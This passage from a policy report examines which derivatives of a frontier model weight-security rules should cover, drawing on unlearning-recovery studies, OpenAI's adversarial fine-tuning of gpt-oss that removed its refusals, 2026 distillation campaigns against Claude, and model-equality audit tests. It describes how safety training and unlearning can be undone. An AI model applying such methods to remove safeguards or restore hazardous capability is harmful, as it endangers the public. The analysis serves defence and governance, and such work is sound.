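2. They trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model, until the two hardly differed.
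3. They trained a student with random starting weights to do the same.
4. They gave all three models 500 steps of training on Korean.

The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student was about as slow as the model that had never been trained on it. An equal-capability test would have put all three in the same class before the last step, but a test of how quickly each learns Korean would separate the formerly bilingual model from the other two.

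The student was just as hard to retrain when its teacher was an ordinary unlearned model, at least with the better unlearning methods. A developer could therefore make an in-house student much harder to retrain by unlearning the teacher before distillation. Unlearning the student afterwards would leave it as easy to retrain as any other unlearned model.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, in which they partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights and then repaired it by distillation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. Results were weaker on WMDP, where a 2-billion-weight model became harder to retrain but scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it used too little data for the repair,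 only 0.015% as much as in the model's original training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the cost of recovering lost capability in a frontier developer's model. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

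The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including lab procedures with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the company's High threshold, by one point on one internal biology test and trailed it on the others. On SecureBio's external tests, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the public model DeepSeek R1. Cybersecurity training made little difference, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either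 area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

A recovery-cost test sets a target score and measures the cost of reaching it, whereas Wallace and colleagues fixed the budget and measured the score. If several million dollars of training doesn't reach the target, the developer learns only that this attempt wasn't enough, and has no recovery cost to put in the ratio.

The study also compared gpt-oss with other public models, as the ratio does. The comparison was uneven because the team didn't retrain the rival models, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated what they could do. In a recovery ratio, the same error would overstate the cost of the public route and keep a copy covered for too long.

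A proper comparison would now be a large project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model's biology scores with those of 12 open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Those scores measure the models' present abilities, and the best scorer might be hard to improve, so a developer would have to retrain several of the models to find the cheapest public route.

Few developers have experience with this. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the tests a necessary step and says they should cover pruning, quantization, distillation and merging as well as fine-tuning.

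### What a measured cost leaves out

Counting operations leaves out the cost of data, which can be far higher than the cost of computing. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* that cost about $70 in chip time used documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and questions together cost more than $200,000 to make. Data that is actually dangerous could be harder to get. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining a model on the exact examples it had forgotten recovered far more than retraining it on substitutes.

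Costs that both routes share push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the attacker needs 20 attempts, and that data and staff cost the same whether the attacker starts from the unlearned copy or the public model. In the earlier example, before the better public model appears:

| Shared cost of data and staff | Total from the copy | Total from the public model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,800 | $2.78 million | 0.001 |
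| $80,000 | $82,800 | $2.86 million | 0.03 |
| $1 million | $1.00 million | $3.78 million | 0.27 |

With a bound of 0.1, the copy loses its protection in the last row. But a state laboratory might already have the data and the staff, so the ratio for that attacker would still be 0.001. A developer has to decide whose costs to count, and the cautious choice is to assume the attacker already has the data.

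Failed attempts are easy to overlook because published results usually show the settings that worked. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and reported the most successful attack. An attacker who didn't know the right setting would also have to spend compute on the failed attempts. A tester who tries too few methods can instead overestimate the cost of recovery. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, and another damaged every model it was used on. A developer who had tried only those two would have concluded that the unlearned models were safe.

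The cost of recovery also depends on skill. The OpenAI team noted that assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A cost measured by a frontier developer's specialists may therefore be too low for an amateur.

The measured cost of restoring a copy is only an upper bound, because someone may find a cheaper method. If one team restores a copy for $10,000, another may find a way to do it for $100. The same is true of the cost measured for the public model, so the ratio of the two could be too high or too low.

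A developer could exploit this by putting less effort into finding a cheap route from its own copy than from the public model. Suppose the cheapest routes really cost $1,000 from the copy and $100,000 from the public model, a ratio of 0.01. If the developer finds the $100,000 route but makes little effort on the copy and reports $20,000, the ratio becomes 0.2 and the copy is released. The rule should require at least as much effort on the copy as on the public model.

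### How quickly public models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

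If hazardous skills followed the same pattern, public models would match a new frontier model about four months after its release, and coverage would then end for all its derivatives. Coverage would end sooner for copies that need some restoring. In the earlier example, the unlearned copy reaches the bound when the public route takes 10²¹ operations. If that number fell from 10²³ by a factor of ten each month, coverage would lapse after two months. Thorough hazard testing and retraining could take much of that time.

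Open models don't lag the frontier by the same amount for every hazard. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that they trail by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. A copy could therefore stop needing protection for one hazard while still needing it for another, and the developer would have to keep the controls in place until no hazard required them. A four-month average is also no guide to what would happen if developers of open models started removing hazardous knowledge or stopped publishing their best work.

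Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually raise the risk from public models to a high or critical level, even if no single release adds much. Under a recovery ratio, each release would free more private copies from protection. This is reasonable for any one file, but the ratio can't show whether the publicly available capability has become dangerous.

### Which of the eight copies the test covers

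The table uses a bound of 0.1 and assumes that the best public model needs 10²³ operations to reach the original's hazard score.

| Copy | Cost of reaching the original's score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Renamed twin | None | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Little or none | Yes |
| 3. Helpful-only version | None | Yes |
| 4. Unlearned copy | 10²⁰ operations, ratio 0.001 | Yes, until public models improve |
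| 5. Bare adapter | No saving without the base model | No, unless the thief can get the base |
| 6. In-house student | Unknown until someone tries to improve it | Depends on the result |
| 7. Outsiders' student | The developer can't retrain a file it doesn't have | Can't be measured |
| 8. Early checkpoint | At most the rest of the training | Probably not |

A thief who has the adapter but not its base model would have to start from a public model like everyone else, so the ratio is 1. If the base model is public, or the thief has already stolen it, adding the adapter costs almost nothing and the ratio falls to about 0. Whether the adapter is covered therefore depends on how well the developer guards the base model.

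The in-house student's 20 billion weights may be too few to support the original's hazardous skills. If so, no amount of training will bring it up to the original's score, and the rule won't cover it, even if someone could cheaply bring it to just below that score, where it might still be dangerous. A developer could avoid this by using a fixed hazard threshold as the target instead.

The checkpoint comes a tenth of the way through training, so finishing would take 90% of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶, more than a thousand times as many as the public route. The same calculation gives an absurd answer for later checkpoints. With 99% of the training done, the remaining 1% takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, still 12 times as many as the public route, although such a checkpoint may already be nearly as capable as the finished model. The remaining training is also only an upper bound on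 the compute needed. A thief interested in one hazard could skip most of it and fine-tune for that hazard, so the developer would have to test that route as well.

### Can anyone settle the answer in advance?

The case for the recovery-cost test is that it fits the reason for guarding weights better than ancestry or current scores do. It keeps the unlearned copy under the controls as long as its lost capability is easy to restore, but it can still exempt the early checkpoint and cover a dangerous distilled student.

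The main objection is that a developer has to decide where to store a file on the day it is made, before the test can be finished. Retraining experiments take time and specialist staff, and a developer may produce hundreds of derivatives. Evaluation error also makes it hard to judge when a retrained copy has reached the original's score. The developer could keep every new file under the controls until someone has tested it, but most files might then stay there permanently.

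Even a careful result can become outdated. If a developer releases a copy because restoring its lost capability looked expensive, a new method could make restoration cheaper and the copy dangerous again. Releasing it because a public model has caught up is fairly safe, since nobody can take back a public model that people have already downloaded.

A safety margin helps only if new methods lower the cost of recovery gradually. Quantization cut the cost of restoring some unlearned models to almost nothing in one step. Suppose a developer had moved an unlearned copy to an ordinary server in September 2024, after finding that retraining it was expensive. When Zhang and colleagues published their quantization results the next month, the developer could have moved the file back, but could not have recovered a copy stolen in the meantime.

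## Does a model that outsiders distil from outputs count?

The model that outsiders distil is the only one of the eight copies that the original's developer can't open, test or retrain. Suppose a rival company sends the hypothetical original millions of questions through its API and trains its own model on the answers. No weights have left the developer's servers, the same 20 people are still the only ones who can read the original's file, and everything the developer has said about access to the weights remains true. But the rival now has a model on its own machines that can do some of what the original can.

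Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reflects this split. It calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft but notes that such attacks don't threaten the confidentiality of an AI service.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, three American companies described such campaigns within two weeks of each other. Google found one that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in other languages. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time. It traced similar attempts to researchers and private companies around the world.

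OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee on February 12. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek working around its access restrictions. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including those three. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the campaigns it measured.

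| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions and conversations |
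| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, preparing training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic.

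Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using evidence such as internet addresses and account data. Such records can show that a company collected answers, but not how much those answers improved its models. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on chips.

The US government has made similar accusations. Science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a White House memorandum of April 23 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation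 "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

### The replies, and doubts about how much distillation helped

Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

In a July 27 statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lack any actual evidence and that many American companies have distilled from Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common practice and threatened countermeasures, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

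The ministry also argued in July that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on them. A short interval makes it unlikely that a developer trained a whole model on answers from the newest American models, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

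Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs.

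A delay at Z.ai is the closest thing to such an experiment. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.ai still depended on outputs from American models. But the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in the same month, so it could evidently still make some progress.

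### How much the answers can carry

Anthropic's reports count exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. The US agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", in the words of the advisory quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). That suggests something like a thousand tokens per exchange, though it is a very loose guide. At 2,000 tokens each:

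- Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 302 billion tokens, or 3% of the 10 trillion that the hypothetical 20-billion-weight student trains on.
- DeepSeek's first 150,000 would contain 300 million tokens, or 0.003%.

If Alibaba's exchanges were long coding sessions averaging 20,000 tokens, its share would rise to 30%. That would still be too little to train the hypothetical student from random weights in the same way.

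But these companies already have their own pretrained models and can use the American answers in later training, which needs far less data. In one project in the Reuters review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. DeepSeek's first campaign, the smallest in the table, collected 30 times as many answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects measures against distillation to affect this later stage most.

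The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learns. During ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, according to Anthropic. In its first campaign, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. A grade may be only a few tokens long and contain nothing to imitate, but thousands of grades can steer a model towards better answers.

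What an outsider can extract also depends on the kind of ability. Style is the easiest to copy because every answer shows the teacher's tone and format. DeepSeek's requests for politically safe replies were about what a model will say. A student that learned only these traits would be no more dangerous than before, and counting it as the protected model would make little sense.

Reasoning is more valuable, and most of the campaigns targeted it. When a teacher's outputs include its reasoning steps, the student can learn the method as well as the answer. Anthropic says its own research found substantial gains in reasoning, coding and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The distilled Llama students discussed earlier kept far less of their teacher's reasoning than of its knowledge, so a large gain could still leave a student well behind its teacher.

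Hazardous knowledge is harder to collect directly because developers try to block answers that contain it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Research at Anthropic found that distillation can raise a student model's hazardous capability even when the answers contain little about dangerous subjects.

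Reporting distillation attempts by model name can miss some of this exposure. Anthropic reports no attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which isn't open to the general public. But Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards, and the US advisory alleges that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3. If so, outsiders have collected answers from the same underlying model, even though Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 is true.

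### Treating the student as a leak

Some people describe distillation in the same terms as stealing weights. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, attributes part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation of U.S. frontier models", as quoted by Just Security. The argument for treating the two alike is strongest when the distilled model matches the original on hazard evaluations, because someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't care whether the weights were stolen or trained on another model's answers. RAND similarly groups distillation with attacks that produce a functional equivalent of the original.

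Calling this a leak is a problem because weight controls don't work on a file someone else holds. The developer can't encrypt the student model, delete it or limit who reads it. A limit on outbound data also does little to stop someone from collecting a small set of answers. At 2,000 tokens per answer and about 4 bytes per token, the 5,000 answers from o1 come to 40 MB. Sending them out under the earlier limit of 100 GB a year would take about three and a half hours.

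A campaign as large as Alibaba's would produce about 1.2 TB of text and take 12 years under the same limit. But a limit that tight would also stop a popular service from answering its customers. If the developer compressed all answers to about 3% of their size, as Rinberg and colleagues managed, the service could answer its honest customers within the limit, but a campaign like Alibaba's would take only about four months.

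If a student model distilled from outputs counted as the original's weights, a developer could follow every weight control and still break its promise to protect those weights whenever a rival trained on the original's answers. No company that sells access to a model could be sure of keeping such a promise. Outsiders would also learn less from a breach, since it could mean either that someone stole the weights or that someone bought a few thousand answers and trained on them.

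The developer does control its own service, so it can check customers' identities, close accounts, share warning signs with other companies and show only a summary of the model's reasoning. The delay at Z.ai and Zhipu's failure with Fable 5 suggest these measures can work. A developer can promise to take them and report on the results, separately from what it says about access to the weights.

### Treating the student as a competitor's model

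On the other view, the student belongs to the company that trained it, and the original's developer should rely on its terms of service or the courts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Google prohibits distilling Gemini without permission. A developer can easily enforce such terms against an account holder by closing the account, but they are less useful against a company like SenseTime that buys recorded conversations from someone else, because the buyer may never have agreed to them.

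Developers may not win if they sue over distillation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Trade-secret claims are also difficult because the law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and developers sell their models' answers to the public. A claim over a model's hidden reasoning would probably be stronger.

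One person told Reuters that some Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins.

The US government has concentrated on the companies that distil. These are its main steps in 2026:

| Date | Step | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | A House committee advances the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would require assessments of attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions |
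| April 23 | White House memorandum | Commits to sharing intelligence with AI companies and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable |
| June 5 | National security memorandum | Tells agencies to work with companies to protect models from distillation |
| September 8 | Joint advisory | Names six companies and recommends detection and information sharing |
| November 19 | Commerce Department rule | Requires licences to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from overseas data centres |

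Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill, and The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* summarises the April memorandum. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, had urged the government to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The November rule restricts computing power, but it applies to companies headquartered in China or another restricted place, whether or not they distil.

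Some American companies oppose broad limits on distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive called distillation an essential technique in a public letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful extraction, according to Caixin Global. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it had used distillation throughout training.

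Another option is to regulate the student itself. A rule based on what a model can do would cover a dangerous student without proof of where its abilities came from. New York's RAISE Act required proof of both distillation and similar capabilities until an amendment removed the clause. A rule based on computation would probably miss most of the help a student gets from the original model. Generating 302 billion tokens for a student would take the hypothetical original about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

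Rules on the student model put the duty on the company that has the file and can secure it. They are harder to enforce when that company is abroad, and they come too late once it has published the weights. Publication could weaken protection for the original developer's own copies, because the EU code's exemption and the recovery ratio both depend on the best public model.

### Distillation with the developer's permission

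Some customers distil a model with the provider's help. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that Google Cloud offers services for this. In these cases, whether weight controls can apply depends on where the student model is stored.

Suppose a bank uses such a service to train a small model that sorts complaints. If the student stays on the provider's servers and the bank can use it only through an API, the provider can treat it much like an in-house student. The provider can inspect the training prompts, run hazard evaluations before the bank starts using the model, limit who can copy the file and delete it. If the bank downloads the student, the provider loses that control and has to rely on the contract. The same is true if the bank has written permission to use the answers but trains the student on its own machines.

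If the cloud company is not the original model's developer, the developer needs a contract requiring the cloud company to protect students as well as the original. Otherwise, the developer could have strict controls on its own model while a capable student is stored in an ordinary customer account on the same cloud.

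## Would a combined rule work, and could a verifier check it?

Each of the three coverage tests misclassifies or fails to classify at least one of the eight copies, so a developer might combine them. The table compares their results. In it, "shared parameters" means shared descent, including ancestors, and the other two tests use the earlier 5-point margin and the bound of 0.1 on the recovery ratio.

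| Copy | Shared parameters | Equal capability | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Renamed twin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 3. Helpful-only version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Unlearned copy | Yes | No | Yes, until public models improve |
| 5. Bare adapter | Unclear | Can't be scored | No, unless the thief can get the base |
| 6. In-house student | No | Depends on its score | Depends on retraining |
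| 7. Outsiders' student | No | Depends on its score | Can't be measured |
| 8. Early checkpoint | Yes | No | Probably not |

### Three ways to combine the tests

An "any test" rule covers a copy that meets at least one of the tests. It covers the first four copies and the checkpoint, as well as the in-house student if it matches the original or someone could cheaply make it do so. It covers the adapter if the developer counts files designed to be added to the original's weights. The only in-house copy it leaves out is a student that is both weak and expensive to improve, which seems right. But the rule never stops covering anything that descends from the original, however harmless. It also has to be limited to derivatives so that it doesn't cover rivals' unrelated models.

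An "all tests" rule covers only the twin, the 4-bit copy and the helpful-only version. It catches almost nothing harmless, but it misses the unlearned copy because of its low score, even though restoring that copy costs about $140 in the earlier example. It also misses a student with random starting weights, even if the student matches the original on every hazard evaluation. A team can get a file out of the controls by making it fail any one test.

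A "descent with exemptions" rule covers every relative of the original until the developer shows that the relative has low capability and a high recovery cost. The early checkpoint starts under the controls and can be exempted once the developer has that evidence. The unlearned copy has to stay under the controls. The adapter does too, if it counts as a relative, because nobody can show low capability for a file that has no score. The rule doesn't cover the strong student. The developer could close this gap by treating models it trains on the original's outputs as descendants, but then weak students would also start under the controls.

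The choice also changes the earlier count of people with access (20 for the original, 150 for the 4-bit copy, 50 for the unlearned copy and 30 for the checkpoint).

| Rule | Dangerous copies that escape | Harmless copies caught | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | None held by the developer | The checkpoint, and any relative that has lost its hazardous skills for good | 250 |
| All tests | Unlearned copy, strong student, and the adapter if a thief has its base | Almost none | 170 |
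| Descent with exemptions | Strong student | The same as for "any test", but only until the developer tests them | 250, then 220 |

Only the "all tests" rule automatically stops applying when public models catch up with the original. The other two need a separate end date, or they will keep protecting files that no longer give a thief anything new.

### The cost of covering too much

The access limits at RAND's middle security level allow at most 170 people in total, even if the groups don't overlap. A developer that counted 250 people with access would have to remove access for at least 80 of them, including people who study the unlearned copy to make models safer.

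Controls designed for large models work badly for small ones. Under the earlier limit of 5% of the weights' size a year, the original could send out roughly 800 tokens a second, but the student could send out only about 16 across all its users. That is too few for a popular product, so the developer would have to protect the student by other means.

Weight controls are even harder to reconcile with running a model on customers' own devices. A student with 2 billion weights takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits per weight and fits on a phone, but anyone who owns the phone can try to copy the file. If the controls cover the student, the developer can't ship it. Open releases raise the same problem. Publishing Meta's distilled model Muse Glimmer would have broken Meta's promise if the promise had covered students and Muse Glimmer's teacher was a protected model.

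If the rule wrongly covers a harmless file, the developer can still release it later, but can't get a stolen file back. That favours covering a file until someone has tested it, provided the testing happens. If it doesn't, teams will look for ways around the rule.

### Would the EU's registry list a quantized copy or a student?

To check any of these rules, a verifier could start from the EU code's appendix on unreleased parameters. One of its goals, as Samwald and colleagues put it, is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters". The measure listed for this goal is a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them. The appendix also calls for alerts when someone copies parameters to a device the company doesn't manage.

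The registry should include the 4-bit copy, since the copy consists of stored parameters and is most naturally considered a version of the original. But a registry of devices and locations could be complete without revealing that the copy exists. An entry such as "server 14, model parameters" doesn't show which version is on the server or what that version was made from.

How a student model is classified depends on whether the company treats it as a version of its teacher and whether the company claims the exemption for models weaker than public ones. Exempt models don't have to be registered, so an exempt student could be missing from the list a verifier would use to find it. A verifier could check a coverage rule only if the registry included exempt files and gave the reason for each exemption.

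Other records required by the code could fill some of the gaps. A company's report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions in use. It must also describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, which should reveal in-house distillation. On request, the company must supply a record of its key decisions about assessing and reducing risk.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets, including their interdependencies, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). An adapter's entry in such an inventory would list the base model it needs.

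### Four checks, in order

**Listing the copies.** The verifier compares the registry with what is in storage. Large files are easy to find, but a 6.4 GB adapter could be mistaken for an ordinary dataset. The verifier needs to search the storage systems directly because a list supplied by the developer could omit some copies.

To trace where a file came from, a verifier needs a record of its parents, the program that made it, the data used and the resulting file's hash. The developer can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone edits the record later, the signature will no longer match, but a matching signature doesn't prove that the record was true in the first place.

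An AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software that went into a model, is a natural place to record this information. It would have to name the model that generated any synthetic data, because otherwise a student model trained on the original's answers would appear unrelated to it.

The verifier can check some records by repeating the work. Rounding the original again with the same simple program and settings should produce an identical 4-bit file, with the same hash. Repeating the student's training would cost about $1.7 million, so the verifier might look at computing bills instead. In the earlier example, generating the student's 10 trillion training tokens cost about $28 million, which would be hard to hide, but a few thousand answers used for fine-tuning would not show up in the bills.

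Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, could reduce the need to trust the developer's staff. The EU code recommends attested hardware, where appropriate, to protect parameters while a model is running. A developer could also use attestation to have sealed machines sign a record of every conversion they carry out.

**Sampling files for provenance tests.** Suppose the developer lists 1,000 model files as unrelated to the original, but 20 of them are related. A verifier that tests 100 files at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. If only one file is related, the chance falls to 10%. Random sampling can therefore reveal sloppy record-keeping, but it will probably miss a single hidden file, which is all a thief needs. The verifier should also pick some files deliberately, starting with those that many people can open.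 Even then, provenance tests won't identify a student model that was trained from random weights.

The verifier repeats the hazard evaluations on files that the developer has exempted, after checking each file's hash to confirm it is the one in storage. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluating most systemic risks. At that rate, one team would need about four years to test 50 exempt files, not counting any attempt to retrain them, so the verifier would have to test only a few from each group of similar files. The code also calls for evaluators to get the version with the fewest safeguards, so the verifier becomes another party with access to sensitive weights.

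### Checking a model through its answers

A verifier who can only send questions to a model can't compute its file's hash. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this situation. It compares a company's served model with reference weights by checking whether the answers from both could have come from the same distribution. The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

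MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the served model's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the share of positions at which they have the same token or character. Suppose the reference answers match each other at an average of 10% of positions, the served model's answers match each other at 12%, and answers from different sets match at 9.5%. The MMD is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. If the two models were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To see whether chance could explain 0.03, the researchers repeatedly draw both sets from the reference model and count how often the MMD is at least that large.

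In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is a particular model served by a particular company. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether those weights were run at full or 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than $1.

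This test is too strict for a coverage rule, which has to recognise altered copies, because it is built to reject them. It would often classify the 4-bit copy as a different model. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. If coverage depended on passing the test, a developer could remove a protected file from the controls with a few minutes of fine-tuning.

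Allowing a larger distance wouldn't solve the problem. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as Llama 3 8B is from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A cut-off that included the altered Llama would also include GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is an unrelated model. Distance is also only a moderate guide to ability. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart on this measure but had similar accuracy on coding problems.

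Later tests have kept the strict definition or relaxed it slightly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the served model among many answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The paper counts a 4-bit copy as a substitution that the test should catch.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for honest differences in how companies run a model. Its test is calibrated on a pool of legitimate configurations and counts only the unusual answers that remain. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints. With a few hundred requests, it could also detect when a company used another model for 10% of its answers. A verifier could add 4-bit and fine-tuned copies to the pool, but someone would first have to decide that they count as the same model, which is the question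 the coverage rule is meant to answer.

These tests could still help with the narrower task of checking whether customers are getting the same model that a developer lets evaluators test remotely. A strict comparison can show that the models differ, but a pass is weaker evidence that they are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, used Gao and colleagues' test and warned that the test doesn't certify honest service, because it compares answers only on the prompts tried.

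### Which audits could reach derivatives?

Illinois enacted SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, a requirement that neither California nor New York has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance.

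The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights". If the framework clearly includes the 4-bit copy, an auditor can check whether that copy had the promised protection. The auditor has little to compare the developer's conduct with if the framework doesn't define which files it covers. The act's definition of a frontier model uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which would probably leave out the hypothetical student.

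The U.S. House text of the proposed FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of review. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate, including for models used only inside the company, and to report at least every six months. If a framework left out quantized copies, an ordinary auditor might have to accept it, but a licensed verifier could call the omission a deficiency.

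The bill would also give both reviewers access to documents, systems and staff, so they could search storage themselves. The Illinois text provides access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which may or may not include systems and staff. Both texts let the developer require on-site review and restrict copying, so an auditor could run provenance tests without taking any weights off-site.

Other governments are still considering independent verification. DLA Piper (2026) describes a separate federal discussion draft that would license verifiers and a Virginia law that requires officials to study whether such a system would work.

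### One access claim, worded in two ways

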